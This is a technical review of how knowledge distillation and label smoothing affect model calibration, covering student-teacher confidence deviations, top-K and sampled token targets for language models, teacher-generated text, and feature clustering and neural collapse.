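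### Students exaggerate their teachers' confidence

Averages don't show which way students deviate from their teachers. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class on each input.

In most of the more than 20 settings tested, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence, whether high or low. On images, this mainly meant that the student was even less confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence was low. For example, if the teacher gave its top class 55 percent, the student might give that class 40 percent. The pattern appeared on test data in all 18 image settings, though only faintly in some. On text, the student was more often even more confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence was high. But in four image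 settings the student was less confident than the teacher on such high-confidence inputs, and four text settings with students of a different size showed no clear pattern.

Part of the drop on difficult images may come from selection rather than distillation. The comparison uses the class that the teacher scored highest, and any second network would tend to score that class lower because it was chosen for its high teacher score. Selection can't explain the extra confidence on text, since it would lower confidence there too.

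Nagarajan and colleagues explain the exaggeration by the order in which gradient descent learns. It fits strong patterns, those that account for much of the variation in the inputs, before weak ones. In linear regression, a teacher that trains for time T learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of a pattern of strength λ. A student that then trains for time t on the teacher's outputs learns

(1 − e^(−λt)) × (1 − e^(−λT))

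The second factor is how much of the pattern the teacher's outputs contain, and the first is how much of that the student has learned so far. Suppose λ is 3 for a strong pattern and 0.5 for a weak one, and each model trains for one unit of time. The teacher learns 95 percent of the strong pattern and 39 percent of the weak one, while the student learns 90 and 15 percent. Stopping the teacher earlier would not have had the same effect, because by the time it had learned 90 percent of the strong pattern, it had already learned 32 percent of the weak one.

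A network has to rely on weak patterns to fit mislabelled examples, so a student should fit them especially badly. Nagarajan and colleagues gave a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels and distilled a 56-layer ResNet into another with the same architecture. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images, and the student had even less. The student fitted 95.6 percent of the training labels, compared with the teacher's 99.9 percent, and this failure to copy the teacher made it more accurate on the test images (72.7 percent compared with 69.8).

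The proof covers only linear regression, although small networks trained on digits behaved the same way. Distillation doesn't always improve accuracy. On ImageNet, where an 18-layer teacher fitted only 78 percent of its training labels, the student still exaggerated the teacher's confidence but was no more accurate than the teacher.

Exaggeration can make a student's probabilities more or less honest. If an image classifier is overconfident on difficult pictures, a student that assigns lower probabilities to its answers on those pictures may be closer to the truth. But a student's probabilities become less accurate when it is even more confident than a text classifier that was already overconfident on easy cases.

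### How much miscalibration students inherit

To test whether a student inherits its teacher's calibration, Zhang and Sabuncu distilled a 34-layer ResNet into another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100. The student's ECE was almost the same as the teacher's when they applied the temperature to both models, but the student was generally much better calibrated than the teacher when they applied it only to the teacher. The theory predicts both results for an overconfident teacher.

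With the teacher-only method, ECE became large again at temperatures above 3 under one of the two loss weightings Zhang and Sabuncu tried, probably because the teacher's targets had become underconfident. At a temperature of 4, the student was very accurate but poorly calibrated, so an engineer who tuned the temperature for accuracy could easily have chosen it. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest tuning the temperature by log loss instead, which depends on both accuracy and calibration.

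A student can disagree with its teacher about many inputs and still have the same ECE. ECE averages over thousands of predictions, so two models can be overconfident by the same amount on different pictures.

A student's accuracy and calibration also depend on which inputs the teacher labels. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in two and trained teachers on one half. Students that learned from their teacher's outputs on that half were more accurate than students that learned from its outputs on the other half, but they had a worse ECE and agreed with the teacher less often. Each teacher had nearly memorised its own half, so its outputs there were close to hard labels, while its outputs on new images contained more of its real uncertainty. Students that learned from both halves combined the advantages.

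Among students of averaged networks, the one that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. Averaging usually improves calibration, so those teachers were worth copying, but closely matching an overconfident single network would not have the same benefit. A student's probabilities can also be more honest than its teacher's. One student, trained on blends of two images, had a lower log loss than its teacher, an average of five networks.

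### Distillation as a way to recalibrate

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, distilled a well-calibrated teacher so that the student would inherit its calibration. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. To build the teacher, they applied a version of temperature scaling to two fine-tuned models and averaged their predictions. They then distilled this teacher into a single model. In one variant, they also removed the temperature from the student and chose the teacher's temperature to make the targets as well calibrated as possible.

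The table gives averages over the tasks. "New dataset" means the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same type, such as a different set of sentence pairs. Brier scores are multiplied by 100.

| | ECE, same dataset | ECE, new dataset | Brier, same dataset | Brier, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.8% | 19.3% | 12.2 | 29.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.4% | 16.4% | 11.9 | 27.5 |
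| Teacher | 4.5% | 15.4% | 11.6 | 26.7 |
| Student, temperature on both models | 5.7% | 17.2% | 12.2 | 28.1 |
| Student, temperature on the teacher only | 4.9% | 15.5% | 12.1 | 27.2 |

The teacher-only student nearly matched its teacher on new datasets and took half as much compute to run. But it was only slightly better on those datasets than temperature scaling, which needs no second round of training and did better on familiar data. An ECE above 15 percent is still poor. Distillation passed on the teacher's calibration, which wasn't good on unfamiliar text.

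Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal also varied the teacher's calibration while keeping its accuracy almost constant. They used temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and averages of one to six models on a small sentence-pair dataset. Students were generally better calibrated when their teachers were. This is better evidence that students inherit calibration than a comparison of unrelated teachers, because changing the temperature leaves a teacher's answers unchanged.

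They then estimated how much of each improvement in the teacher reached the student on new datasets. The median was 111 percent for temperature scaling but only 41 percent for averaging. Both figures are imprecise because they cover only a handful of calibration measures. The difference makes sense if students copy a teacher's general level of confidence better than its probabilities for individual inputs. Temperature scaling mostly changes the general level, whereas averaging also changes which inputs get low-confidence predictions.

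### Whether better calibrated teachers make more accurate students

Menon and colleagues compared ResNet teachers of different depths and found that the best student came from the teacher with the best probabilities, even though another teacher was more accurate. They found the same relationship with decision trees on an artificial checkerboard problem, where they knew the true probabilities. They trained teacher trees with depths from 4 to 8 and distilled each into a tree of depth 4. The teacher of depth 6 had the smallest squared error, and its students were best at ranking positive cases above negative ones. Deeper trees could represent the pattern better, but their predictions varied too much from one training sample to the next.

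In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) examined how teachers' calibration related to their students' accuracy, using 17 ready-made teachers on CIFAR-100. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that covers every class, not only the top one, and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92 percent of the variation in student accuracy for one student design and 90 percent for another, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68 and 56 percent.

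The 17 teachers behind these correlations also differ in architecture and size, either of which could affect both their calibration and how easily a student learns from them. Changing the calibration of a single teacher is a better test. When Kim, Park and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the teachers in six pairs of related networks, every student's accuracy rose, by 0.13 to 0.99 percentage points and by 0.46 on average. The gains were between 0.21 and 0.45 points with a more elaborate distillation method. Each figure is an average of three runs, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Calibration therefore seems to help, but much less than one might expect from the correlations alone.

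Their explanation is that an overconfident teacher's output resembles a mixture of a calibrated distribution and a hard label. Let λ be the weight on the distillation loss and k the share of the hard label in that mixture. The student then effectively trains with these weights:

hard label: 1 − λ + λk
calibrated distribution: λ(1 − k)

With λ = 0.9 and k = 0.5, more than half of the weight falls on hard labels, though the engineer intended a tenth. This account assumes the teacher is overconfident about the right class. When the teacher is wrong, its excess confidence gives the student a false label.

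Raising the temperature also makes the targets softer, so these experiments can't show whether the student benefits from the targets' honesty or their softness. Students may benefit from targets softer than the true probabilities, since in Menon and colleagues' test the best temperature for the student was higher than the best temperature for the teacher's probabilities.

### More accurate students with worse calibration

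*Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of accuracy and calibration diverging. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, as a teacher for five text classification tasks. They rewarded the teacher for spreading its probability across classes when it was wrong or unsure, and corrected its mistakes before using its outputs to train the student. For example, if the teacher gave a wrong class 80 percent and the right class 10 percent, their rule moved 40 points from the wrong class to the right one, so the student's target became 40 percent for the wrong class and 50 percent for the right one.

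Small students became much more accurate. A four-layer student averaged 92.5 percent over the five tasks, compared with 88.2 percent after ordinary distillation. Part of this gain could come from the corrections, which add information from the true labels. But the softer teacher also helped on its own. When Kim, Kim and colleagues substituted it for the ordinary teacher in four other distillation methods, accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons and fell in four, even though the softer teacher was slightly less accurate on several tasks.

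Students trained with Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation were badly calibrated. The table compares them with the best result among three other distillation methods. Its last two columns give the average confidence on wrong answers only.

| | ECE, best other method | ECE, new method | Confidence when wrong, lowest other method | Confidence when wrong, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 3.9% | 35.9% | 74.7% | 27.7% |
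| CLINC150 | 2.1% | 39.4% | 73.0% | 23.6% |
| TREC | 1.3% | 18.2% | 87.0% | 56.6% |
| MASSIVE | 5.9% | 10.1% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| AG News | 0.9% | 6.1% | 79.4% | 80.1% |

On Banking77, a set of customer questions in 77 categories, the student was right more than 90 percent of the time, but its average confidence was probably below 60 percent. This underconfidence is unsurprising because a loss is no longer proper when it rewards spread-out predictions.

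Kim, Kim and colleagues emphasise the last two columns, which they present as calibration error on wrong predictions. Accuracy on wrong predictions is always zero, so this error equals the average confidence on them, and anything that lowers confidence everywhere reduces it. A useless model that gave all 77 categories equal probability would have an error of only 1.3 percent. They acknowledge that ECE over all predictions got worse, and argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence. It may be safer in a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, but a student that understates its confidence by 36 points would hand over many questions it had answered correctly.

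The method did improve discrimination. On Banking77, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent after ordinary distillation. The students also distinguished familiar questions from unfamiliar ones better. Label smoothing had almost the opposite effect in image classifiers, where it often improved calibration but made the ranking of answers by confidence worse. The students' underconfidence is also easier to fix than poor ranking, since a temperature below 1 would raise their confidence without changing their answers.

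### Targets based on human disagreement

A teacher trained on hard labels gets no direct information about which inputs are ambiguous. Suppose it has memorised two photographs and gives "cat" 99.9 percent for each, although one clearly shows a cat and only seven in ten people would call the other a cat. A single temperature flattens both predictions equally, so it can't produce targets of 100 percent for the first and 70 percent for the second. Annotators' vote shares provide those targets directly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* found that a hard-label model's uncertainty on new inputs only partly follows human disagreement. A student could therefore copy such a teacher perfectly and still miss much of the ambiguity.

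Vote shares measure how ambiguous an image is to people, which can differ from how hard it is for a network to classify. If every annotator recognises a rare breed of dog, the target is 100 percent, the same as a hard label. A small student may memorise that photograph and then be overconfident about the next dog of the same breed. A teacher that also has difficulty classifying the breed can pass on some uncertainty through its labels for new photographs.

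## Experiments on distillation and the token probabilities of language models

A teacher that classifies photographs can give its student a probability for every class. This is harder for a teacher language model, which produces about 100,000 probabilities at every position in a text. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing them all for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Engineers can instead run the teacher alongside the student, which takes more computation, or store only part of each distribution, such as the top few tokens, a random sample or a single token. The student's calibration depends heavily on which part they keep.

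### The full distribution and the top token

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) pretrained teachers of seven sizes on web text with ordinary log loss. The teachers' next-token predictions had an ECE of only 0.4 to 0.6 percent. They then trained students with 198 million parameters, some on a teacher's full distribution and others, at the other extreme, on its top token alone as a hard label. They compared the students' confidence with how often the student's top token came next in real text, and with how often it matched the teacher's top token.

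| Training target | Confidence compared with the real text | Confidence compared with the teacher's top token |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | calibrated | underconfident |
| Top token only | overconfident | calibrated |

All four results follow from the rule that the best prediction is the average target. Suppose the teacher correctly gives four tokens 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A student trained on the full distribution learns to give the first token 70 percent. This matches how often that token comes next in real text, but it is too low as a forecast of the teacher's top token, which is the first token every time. A student trained only on the teacher's top token learns to give the first token 100 percent, which is correct as a forecast of the teacher's top token but 30 points too high for the text.

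A small student can't always predict its teacher's top token. Suppose it can't distinguish two kinds of context, one three times as common as the other. In the common kind, the teacher correctly gives "Paris" 60 percent and "London" 40, and in the rare kind it correctly gives the reverse. A student trained only on the teacher's top tokens learns to give "Paris" 75 percent, because "Paris" is the top token that often, but "Paris" occurs only 55 percent of the time. If the teacher could correctly give its top token 90 percent in both kinds, "Paris" would occur 70 percent of the time, and the student's error would shrink from 20 points to 5. This may be why Busbridge and colleagues found less overconfidence in the students of larger teachers, whose top tokens are right more often.

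More training widened the calibration gap between students trained on the two targets. When Busbridge and colleagues increased the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion, ECE on real text fell for students trained on the teacher's full distribution and rose for those trained on only its top token. More data brings a student closer to its target, even if the target is wrong.

More distillation data can also remove a student's advantage over its teacher. A student larger than its teacher could reach a lower log loss on real text, but with still more distillation data, its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. Theory predicts this for a student large enough to copy its teacher.

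Students trained on the full distribution did look underconfident compared with large teachers. On inputs where the student's confidence was low, the teacher's was higher on average. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that the student had trouble learning unlikely outcomes, but a student with honest probabilities and less information than its teacher would show the same gap. In the two-city example, a student trained on the full distribution correctly gives "Paris" 55 percent, while the teacher gives 60 percent to whichever city it ranks first.

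These students were much better calibrated than most of the distilled classifiers, probably because their teachers were already well calibrated. Most of the models trained on each piece of text only once, and teacher and student used separate text, so the teacher could not repeat labels it had memorised. The best distillation temperature was 1 for every model size tested, which is lower than the best temperature for many classifiers, presumably because these teachers' probabilities needed no correction.

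The choice of divergence also affected the student's log loss. When Busbridge and colleagues distilled a teacher with 1.8 billion parameters into a student with 546 million, the student's log loss on real text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. In theory, reverse KL makes a student with limited capacity overconfident, which would raise its log loss, but log loss alone can't distinguish overconfidence from other errors.

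### Keeping the top K tokens

A common compromise is to store only the teacher's K most probable tokens and their probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 50, 20 and 10 percent and spreads the remaining 20 percent over the rest of the vocabulary. If K is 3, the stored probabilities add up to 80 percent. Rescaling them to add up to 100 percent gives a target of 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent for the three tokens and zero for every other token.

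Leaving out the rescaling makes no difference, as Anshumann and colleagues prove. Let S be the total probability of the stored tokens, here 0.8. Write t(k) for the stored probability of token k, which is zero if the engineer dropped it, and m(k) for the student's probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of token k is

S × m(k) − t(k)

With the full distribution, S is 1 and the gradient is zero when m(k) equals t(k). With S = 0.8, it is zero when m(k) equals t(k)/0.8, which gives 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent again. For a dropped token, the gradient is 0.8 × m(k), which is always positive, so training keeps lowering that token's logit. The student's probabilities must add up to 1 even when the targets don't, so training pushes the stored tokens' probabilities above their targets.

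The inflation factor is 1/S, which varies with the context. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 99 percent, truncation changes almost nothing. If many continuations are plausible, S is low and the student becomes far too confident. A single temperature applied afterwards therefore can't undo the effect exactly.

Anshumann and colleagues measured this by pretraining students with 300 million parameters under a 3-billion-parameter teacher that was itself almost perfectly calibrated.

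| What the student trains on | ECE | Log loss on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 tokens | 10.6% | 3.04 |
| Top 12 | 4.7% | 2.87 |
| Top 50 | 2.2% | 2.80 |
| Top 300 | 1.5% | 2.76 |
| Full distribution | 0.7% | 2.75 |
| Real text only, plain log loss | 1.2% | 2.81 |

Small differences in ECE mean little here, because the paper gives 1.2 percent for plain log loss in one place and 0.4 percent in another, but the trend with K is much too large to be noise. With 25 tokens or fewer, the student also had a worse log loss than one trained without a teacher. A small network that classified artificial data points became overconfident in the same way, so the cause is the truncated target, not something peculiar to language.

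Busbridge and colleagues also found that truncating the teacher's distribution to its top 128 tokens raised the student's log loss by 0.11. Giving a weight of 30 percent to ordinary log loss on the real text brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of full distillation. They did not measure the calibration of these mixtures. In theory, the mixture reduces the bias but does not remove it. For the teacher in the example with K = 3, the ideal student would give the top token 58.75 percent, compared with 62.5 percent under truncation alone and the correct 50 percent.

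### Where to put the missing probability

An engineer who knows how much probability is missing can assign it somewhere. Anshumann and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, here with K = 50.

| Destination of the missing probability | ECE | Log loss on real text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.80 |
| All tokens equally | 0.4% | 2.85 |
| One extra outcome meaning "any other token" | 0.4% | 2.77 |
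| The token that came next in the real text | 1.3% | 2.76 |

Spreading the missing probability equally across the tokens, a form of label smoothing, gave excellent calibration by ECE but a worse log loss than training without a teacher. ECE depends only on the top token, whose probability is now right. The rest of the distribution is wrong, because a rare but sensible word gets the same share as a meaningless fragment. With 20 percent missing and 100,000 tokens, each would get 0.0002 percent.

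The extra outcome avoids most of that damage. The student learns the right total probability for the dropped tokens, and the stored tokens receive the same gradients as in full distillation. But the student gets no information from the teacher about how to divide that total among the dropped tokens, which probably explains the remaining gap in log loss.

Giving the missing probability to the real next token adds information about rare tokens, and it produced the lowest log loss of the three, but it leaves some overconfidence. In the example with K = 3, the top token already has 50 percent and also receives the missing 20 percent in half of all cases, so its average target is 60 percent. This is consistent with the measured ECE at K = 5, which was 4.4 percent, compared with 7.7 percent without the repair.

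### Random samples of the distribution

Anshumann and colleagues recommend sampling instead. They draw 50 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, with repeats allowed, and use each token's share of the draws as its target. In the example, the three likely tokens receive 25, 10 and 5 draws on average, and all the others together receive 10. The average target therefore equals the teacher's distribution. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the expected gradient is the same as in full distillation. The 50 draws contain about 12 different tokens on average, so they take little space to store.

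At any single position, the top 12 tokens approximate the teacher better than a random sample does. Anshumann and colleagues prove that no other set of K tokens has a smaller total error after rescaling than the top K. But truncation favours likely tokens at every position, while the errors of random samples tend to cancel over millions of positions. When the researchers compared training gradients with those of full distillation, the direction differed by 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and by 4 degrees for random samples with 12 tokens. Even with the top 300 tokens, the difference was 30 degrees.

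They repeated the comparison at a larger scale, distilling Llama-3-8B into a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens. The benchmark score is an average over language-understanding tasks.

| What the student trains on | ECE | Log loss on real text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text only, plain log loss | 0.3% | 2.37 | 55.6 |
| Top 12 tokens | 4.7% | 2.50 | 56.6 |
| Top 50 tokens | 1.8% | 2.40 | 57.1 |
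| Sample with 12 different tokens | 0.2% | 2.35 | 57.5 |
| Full distribution | 0.2% | 2.34 | 57.5 |

Both truncated students scored higher on the benchmarks than the student that had no teacher, although their probabilities were worse. Developers who judge distillation by benchmark scores could easily miss the damage.

A student trained on unbiased targets can still be miscalibrated if the engineer reweights the examples. In one variant, Anshumann and colleagues gave plain log loss a weight of 10 percent and used a higher learning rate for tokens that were hard for the teacher to predict. Log loss improved to 2.32, but ECE rose to 1.7 percent because the student became underconfident. They suspect that the higher learning rate gave too much weight to unlikely tokens.

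### Text written by the teacher

A teacher generates text by drawing one token at a time from its distribution, and each draw is a hard label. Training on generated text is therefore the extreme case of random sampling, and the average target depends on how the teacher generates the text. The table continues the example of a teacher that gives four tokens 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. Top-p sampling, a common setting, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

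| How the teacher chooses each token | Average target |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70, 20, 10, 0 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 78, 22, 0, 0 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 91, 7, 2, 0 |
| Always the most probable token (greedy decoding) | 100, 0, 0, 0 |

Only the first setting preserves the teacher's probabilities. The others make the student more confident than its teacher, and someone who receives only the generated text can't correct for this because the text doesn't include the probabilities used to generate it.

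Many developers also discard generated solutions that reach a wrong answer. Suppose a teacher uses method A for half of its attempts and method B for the other half, and that A succeeds 90 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Among the successful solutions, 75 percent use method A, so the student learns to choose it 75 percent of the time. This is useful for solving problems, but the student's probabilities no longer describe how the teacher behaves, and its training text never contains a confident step that led to a wrong answer. Problems that the teacher never solves are left out of the training text, so the student sees too few hard ones.

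Few studies have directly measured these effects on calibration. The closest evidence for greedy decoding comes from Busbridge and colleagues, who found that students trained to predict the teacher's top token were overconfident. However, those students were trained on real text, and only the labels came from the teacher.

Developers of released models have used several of these methods. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's foundation models among the families that used distillation in pretraining. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 describes sampling 256 tokens per position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, setting the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaling the rest. This resembles the unbiased method, but it still favors likely tokens if each sampled token keeps the teacher's own probability instead of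 its share of the draws, because likely tokens are nearly always in the sample and rare ones are often missing. The bias should be small where 256 tokens hold almost all the probability, and larger where thousands of rare tokens hold a good part of it.

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, also from 2025, describes the other approach. The company fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 texts, most of them reasoning that R1's training pipeline had filtered for correct answers. Developers without access to a teacher's weights may have little choice but to train on its text, since OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, returned probabilities for only the five most probable tokens.

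### Overconfident teachers

The teachers discussed so far were pretrained models with good calibration. Fine-tuning often makes a language model overconfident, and a student can inherit that overconfidence. In *FIRST* (2024), Shum, Xu and colleagues tried to correct the teacher's probabilities before passing them on. They fine-tuned teachers with 13 or 33 billion parameters and stored the top five tokens at each position, which held more than 95 percent of the probability. They then distilled the teachers into students with 7 billion parameters.

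The table gives ECE averaged over three pairs of models and two sets of questions. In the first column, the models were trained on the same kind of question as in the test. In the second, they were trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model.

| | Trained on similar questions | Trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| Student, hard labels | 9.1% | 20.6% |
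| Student, teacher's top five tokens | 7.3% | 11.2% |
| Student, top five after smoothing | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Student, top five after temperature scaling | 3.7% | 6.1% |

The second column also shows what happens when a student learns from another model's text. The student that treated each token of the Alpaca answers as a hard label had an ECE of about 21 percent. Replacing those labels with a second teacher's probabilities for the same text nearly halved the ECE, while accuracy stayed at about 40 percent.

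Smoothing was unreliable. Shum and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the top token's probability and divided it equally among the other four tokens. If the amount is 10 points, a teacher's top two probabilities of 45 and 40 percent become 35 and 42.5 percent, so the second token now ranks above the first. For one pair of models, smoothing raised ECE on yes-or-no questions from 4 to 19 percent.

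In the paper's formula, the successful repair divides the teacher's probabilities by a constant c before applying softmax, whereas ordinary temperature scaling divides the logits. This limits how confident any target can be. If c is 0.3 and the teacher is certain of one of five tokens, the target gives that token 87.5 percent and each of the others about 3 percent. The repair therefore lowers confidence even where the teacher is rightly certain, much as label smoothing does. Shum and colleagues tested it only on single-token answers to questions with fixed options, and chose c for these questions on validation data. In free text the reduction would compound from token to token. The repair also does not use the teacher's hidden states, which can be better calibrated than its outputs.

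### Ignoring the teacher when it is unsure

In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) argue that a student should not always copy an uncertain teacher, because the student's own prediction may be better. At each token, their method, CaRE-KD, uses forward KL if the teacher's distribution is at least as concentrated as the student's, and reverse KL otherwise. It also skips some training batches in which the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student unusually confident. It estimates uncertainty by running each model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the predictions vary.

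This design weakens or removes the updates that would make an overconfident student less confident. The calibration results for GPT-2 students on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers, are consistent with this. The students' next-token accuracy ranged from 43 to 47 percent.

| Loss | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 67% | 22% |
| Reverse KL | 77% | 31% |
| CaRE-KD, softest setting | 68% | 28% |
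| CaRE-KD, default setting | 79% | 34% |

In the paper's conclusion, Sengupta and colleagues describe CaRE-KD's students as better calibrated than those trained with fixed divergences, but in the appendix they withdraw that claim for ECE on real answers. There they call the forward-KL student underconfident, although its confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 20 points. They also object that the test accepts only one reference answer when several continuations may be valid, and that ECE therefore mainly penalises concentrated predictions.

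A single reference is a fair test of token probabilities, though that objection would matter if we were judging the quality of the student's text. If three continuations are equally common, an honest model gives each about 33 percent, and each is the reference about a third of the time. Anshumann and colleagues used the same kind of test on their pretrained students, with one real next token, and several had an ECE below 1 percent. Even the forward-KL student here had a much higher ECE, perhaps because its teacher was overconfident or it trained on a small dataset.

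In the same experiments, Sengupta and colleagues tested factual accuracy by using GPT-5-Mini to score the students' answers from 0 to 100 for factual consistency with a reference. For the smallest GPT-2 student, the average score was 16.7 with forward KL, 17.0 with reverse KL and 21.0 with the new token-level loss. For a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA student, the averages were 27.9, 34.7 and 33.8, respectively. Forward KL scored lowest of all the losses in four of the five model pairs, although it gave the best calibration on Dolly.

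These results can both be right. A student that spreads its probability widely will sometimes pick an unlikely token when it generates text, and one bad token can spoil an answer. Concentrating the distribution avoids some of those errors but makes the probabilities less accurate. However, the factuality comparison covers only different ways of using soft targets, so it doesn't show whether soft targets cause fewer false statements than hard labels. The evidence that skipping batches reduces how often the teacher passes on falsehoods is also weak. The teacher's factuality score was 25.2 on text the rule would skip and 28.6 elsewhere, a difference that Sengupta and colleagues consider suggestive at most.

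### Distilling the result of reasoning

A teacher can often improve its answer by reasoning first, and its probabilities after reasoning can serve as the target for a student that answers immediately. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a 27-billion-parameter model that chooses among listed options in a single pass. If the teacher's immediate answer has at least 80 percent confidence, the target is the immediate distribution. Otherwise, the target is the average of the distributions before and after reasoning. The loss weights the forward KL divergence from the target at 70 percent and log loss on the correct answer at 30 percent.

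The student can't reproduce the reasoning, so it may not distinguish between questions with different targets. Minimizing forward KL leads it to predict the average of those targets, which keeps it calibrated if the targets are calibrated.

GLiDE V1.2 had an ECE of 2.0 percent in October 2026 on the hidden test questions of the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public leaderboard. Its average confidence (82.6 percent) exceeded its accuracy (81.5 percent) by 1.1 points, while the other nine models in the top ten were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. Its confidence was above 90 percent for 56 percent of its answers, and 97.4 percent of those were right. The leaderboard's maintainers ran the test, though GLiDE's developers wrote the paper.

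Allahyar and colleagues attribute the calibration to soft targets and stress that they did not fit a temperature after training. But they did something similar during training. In the final stage, the target is the softmax of a weighted sum of several teachers' log-probabilities, with each weight between 0 and 4. With a single teacher, the weight would be the inverse of a temperature, so a weight of 2 would be the same as a temperature of 0.5. They chose the weights by log loss on held-out questions, which is also how engineers choose a temperature. This recalibrated the teachers' combined probabilities before the student was trained on them.

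No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of soft targets on calibration, and averaging the weights of separately trained copies may also have improved it. When Allahyar and colleagues replaced hard labels with soft targets in an early stage, accuracy rose from 88.4 to 89.2 percent, a difference they consider within the variation between runs, and they did not report ECE.

The model's probabilities were least reliable on questions of factual knowledge, where its ECE was 7.5 percent, compared with 1.8 percent on language tasks. Distillation is risky for such questions because a teacher that has learned a fact trains the student to answer confidently even if the student has not learned it. Allahyar and colleagues therefore included "I don't know" among the options for these questions and based its target on the student's own confidence before the final stage, rather than copying the teachers'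 uncertainty.

They also trained smaller models to match the output distribution of a later 27-billion-parameter version, which had an ECE of 2.1 percent. The 9-billion-parameter student was about as well calibrated as its teacher, with an ECE of 1.7 percent, but the three smallest students had ECEs of 4.9 to 7.6 percent. Having less information than its teacher would not by itself make a student miscalibrated under forward KL, so the smallest models must also have learned their targets imperfectly.

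## Measurements of representations inside smoothed and distilled models

A classifier computes its logits from the numbers in its last hidden layer, usually called features. Researchers have compared these features, and those of earlier layers, in ordinary, smoothed and distilled networks. They measure how tightly inputs of the same class cluster, test whether the features are useful for a new task, train probes, and disable single components to see which ones a network relies on.

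None of these methods detects a distorted belief by itself. Suppose the true chance of an outcome is 70 percent and a smoothed network outputs 65.5 percent, as an ideal learner would with four classes and ε = 0.1. If a probe trained on real outcomes can recover the 70 percent from the hidden states, smoothing has changed only the output. If no probe can distinguish the 70 percent cases from the 50 percent ones, the network has lost information. Showing a distorted belief would require evidence that the network also uses the wrong number elsewhere. For example, a language model might give a drug's side effect a 5 percent chance when the true rate is 0.1 percent, and then advise against the drug because of that estimate.

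### Tight clusters in smoothed networks

A classifier computes the logit for each class by multiplying the features x by a list of weights w, which Müller and colleagues call the class's template. The squared distance between the two is

‖x − w‖² = x·x − 2 x·w + w·w

The first term is the same for every class and the last usually varies little between classes, so a higher logit for a class means the features are closer to that class's template. A smoothed label requires one high logit and equal logits for all the other classes. Training on it therefore pulls the features towards the correct class's template and keeps them equally far from the other templates.

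Müller and colleagues visualized this effect by projecting the features of images from three classes onto the plane through those classes' templates. With hard labels, each class formed a broad cluster. With ε = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The pattern appeared in three architectures on three datasets, even where smoothing did not change accuracy. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar effect on handwritten digits, where smoothing tied most neurons in the last hidden layer to one digit each.

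In the tight clusters, the representations of images of the same class differ less from one another. In an ImageNet network trained on hard labels, the features varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, a fish, so a researcher could perhaps have measured how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing almost eliminated this variation.

To estimate the loss of information, Müller and colleagues also took 600 training images from two classes and measured how much the difference between the two class logits indicates about which image the network was shown. This mutual information can range from 0 to ln 600, about 6.4. It rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, and ended slightly above ln 2, about 0.7. Identifying the class alone takes ln 2, so the logit difference contained almost no information beyond the label.

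The estimate covers only one number per image, and only training images. On CIFAR-100, one smoothed cluster was very tight for training images, but for test images it spread towards the centre, across the full range of confidence. The network therefore still responded differently to clear and doubtful images that it had not memorised. This fits the finding that a smoothed network's full set of logits retains most of the information needed to rank its answers.

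### Neural collapse

Hard labels also produce tight clusters if training continues long enough. In neural collapse, the features of each class converge on their average, and the class averages spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, trained ResNets for 800 epochs on three image datasets, with hard labels and with ε = 0.05. Both kinds of network collapsed, the smoothed ones faster and further. The smoothed networks also had more evenly spaced class averages than hard-label networks with equally tight clusters. Smoothing favours even spacing because its loss, unlike log loss on hard labels, is lowest when all the wrong classes get the same probability.

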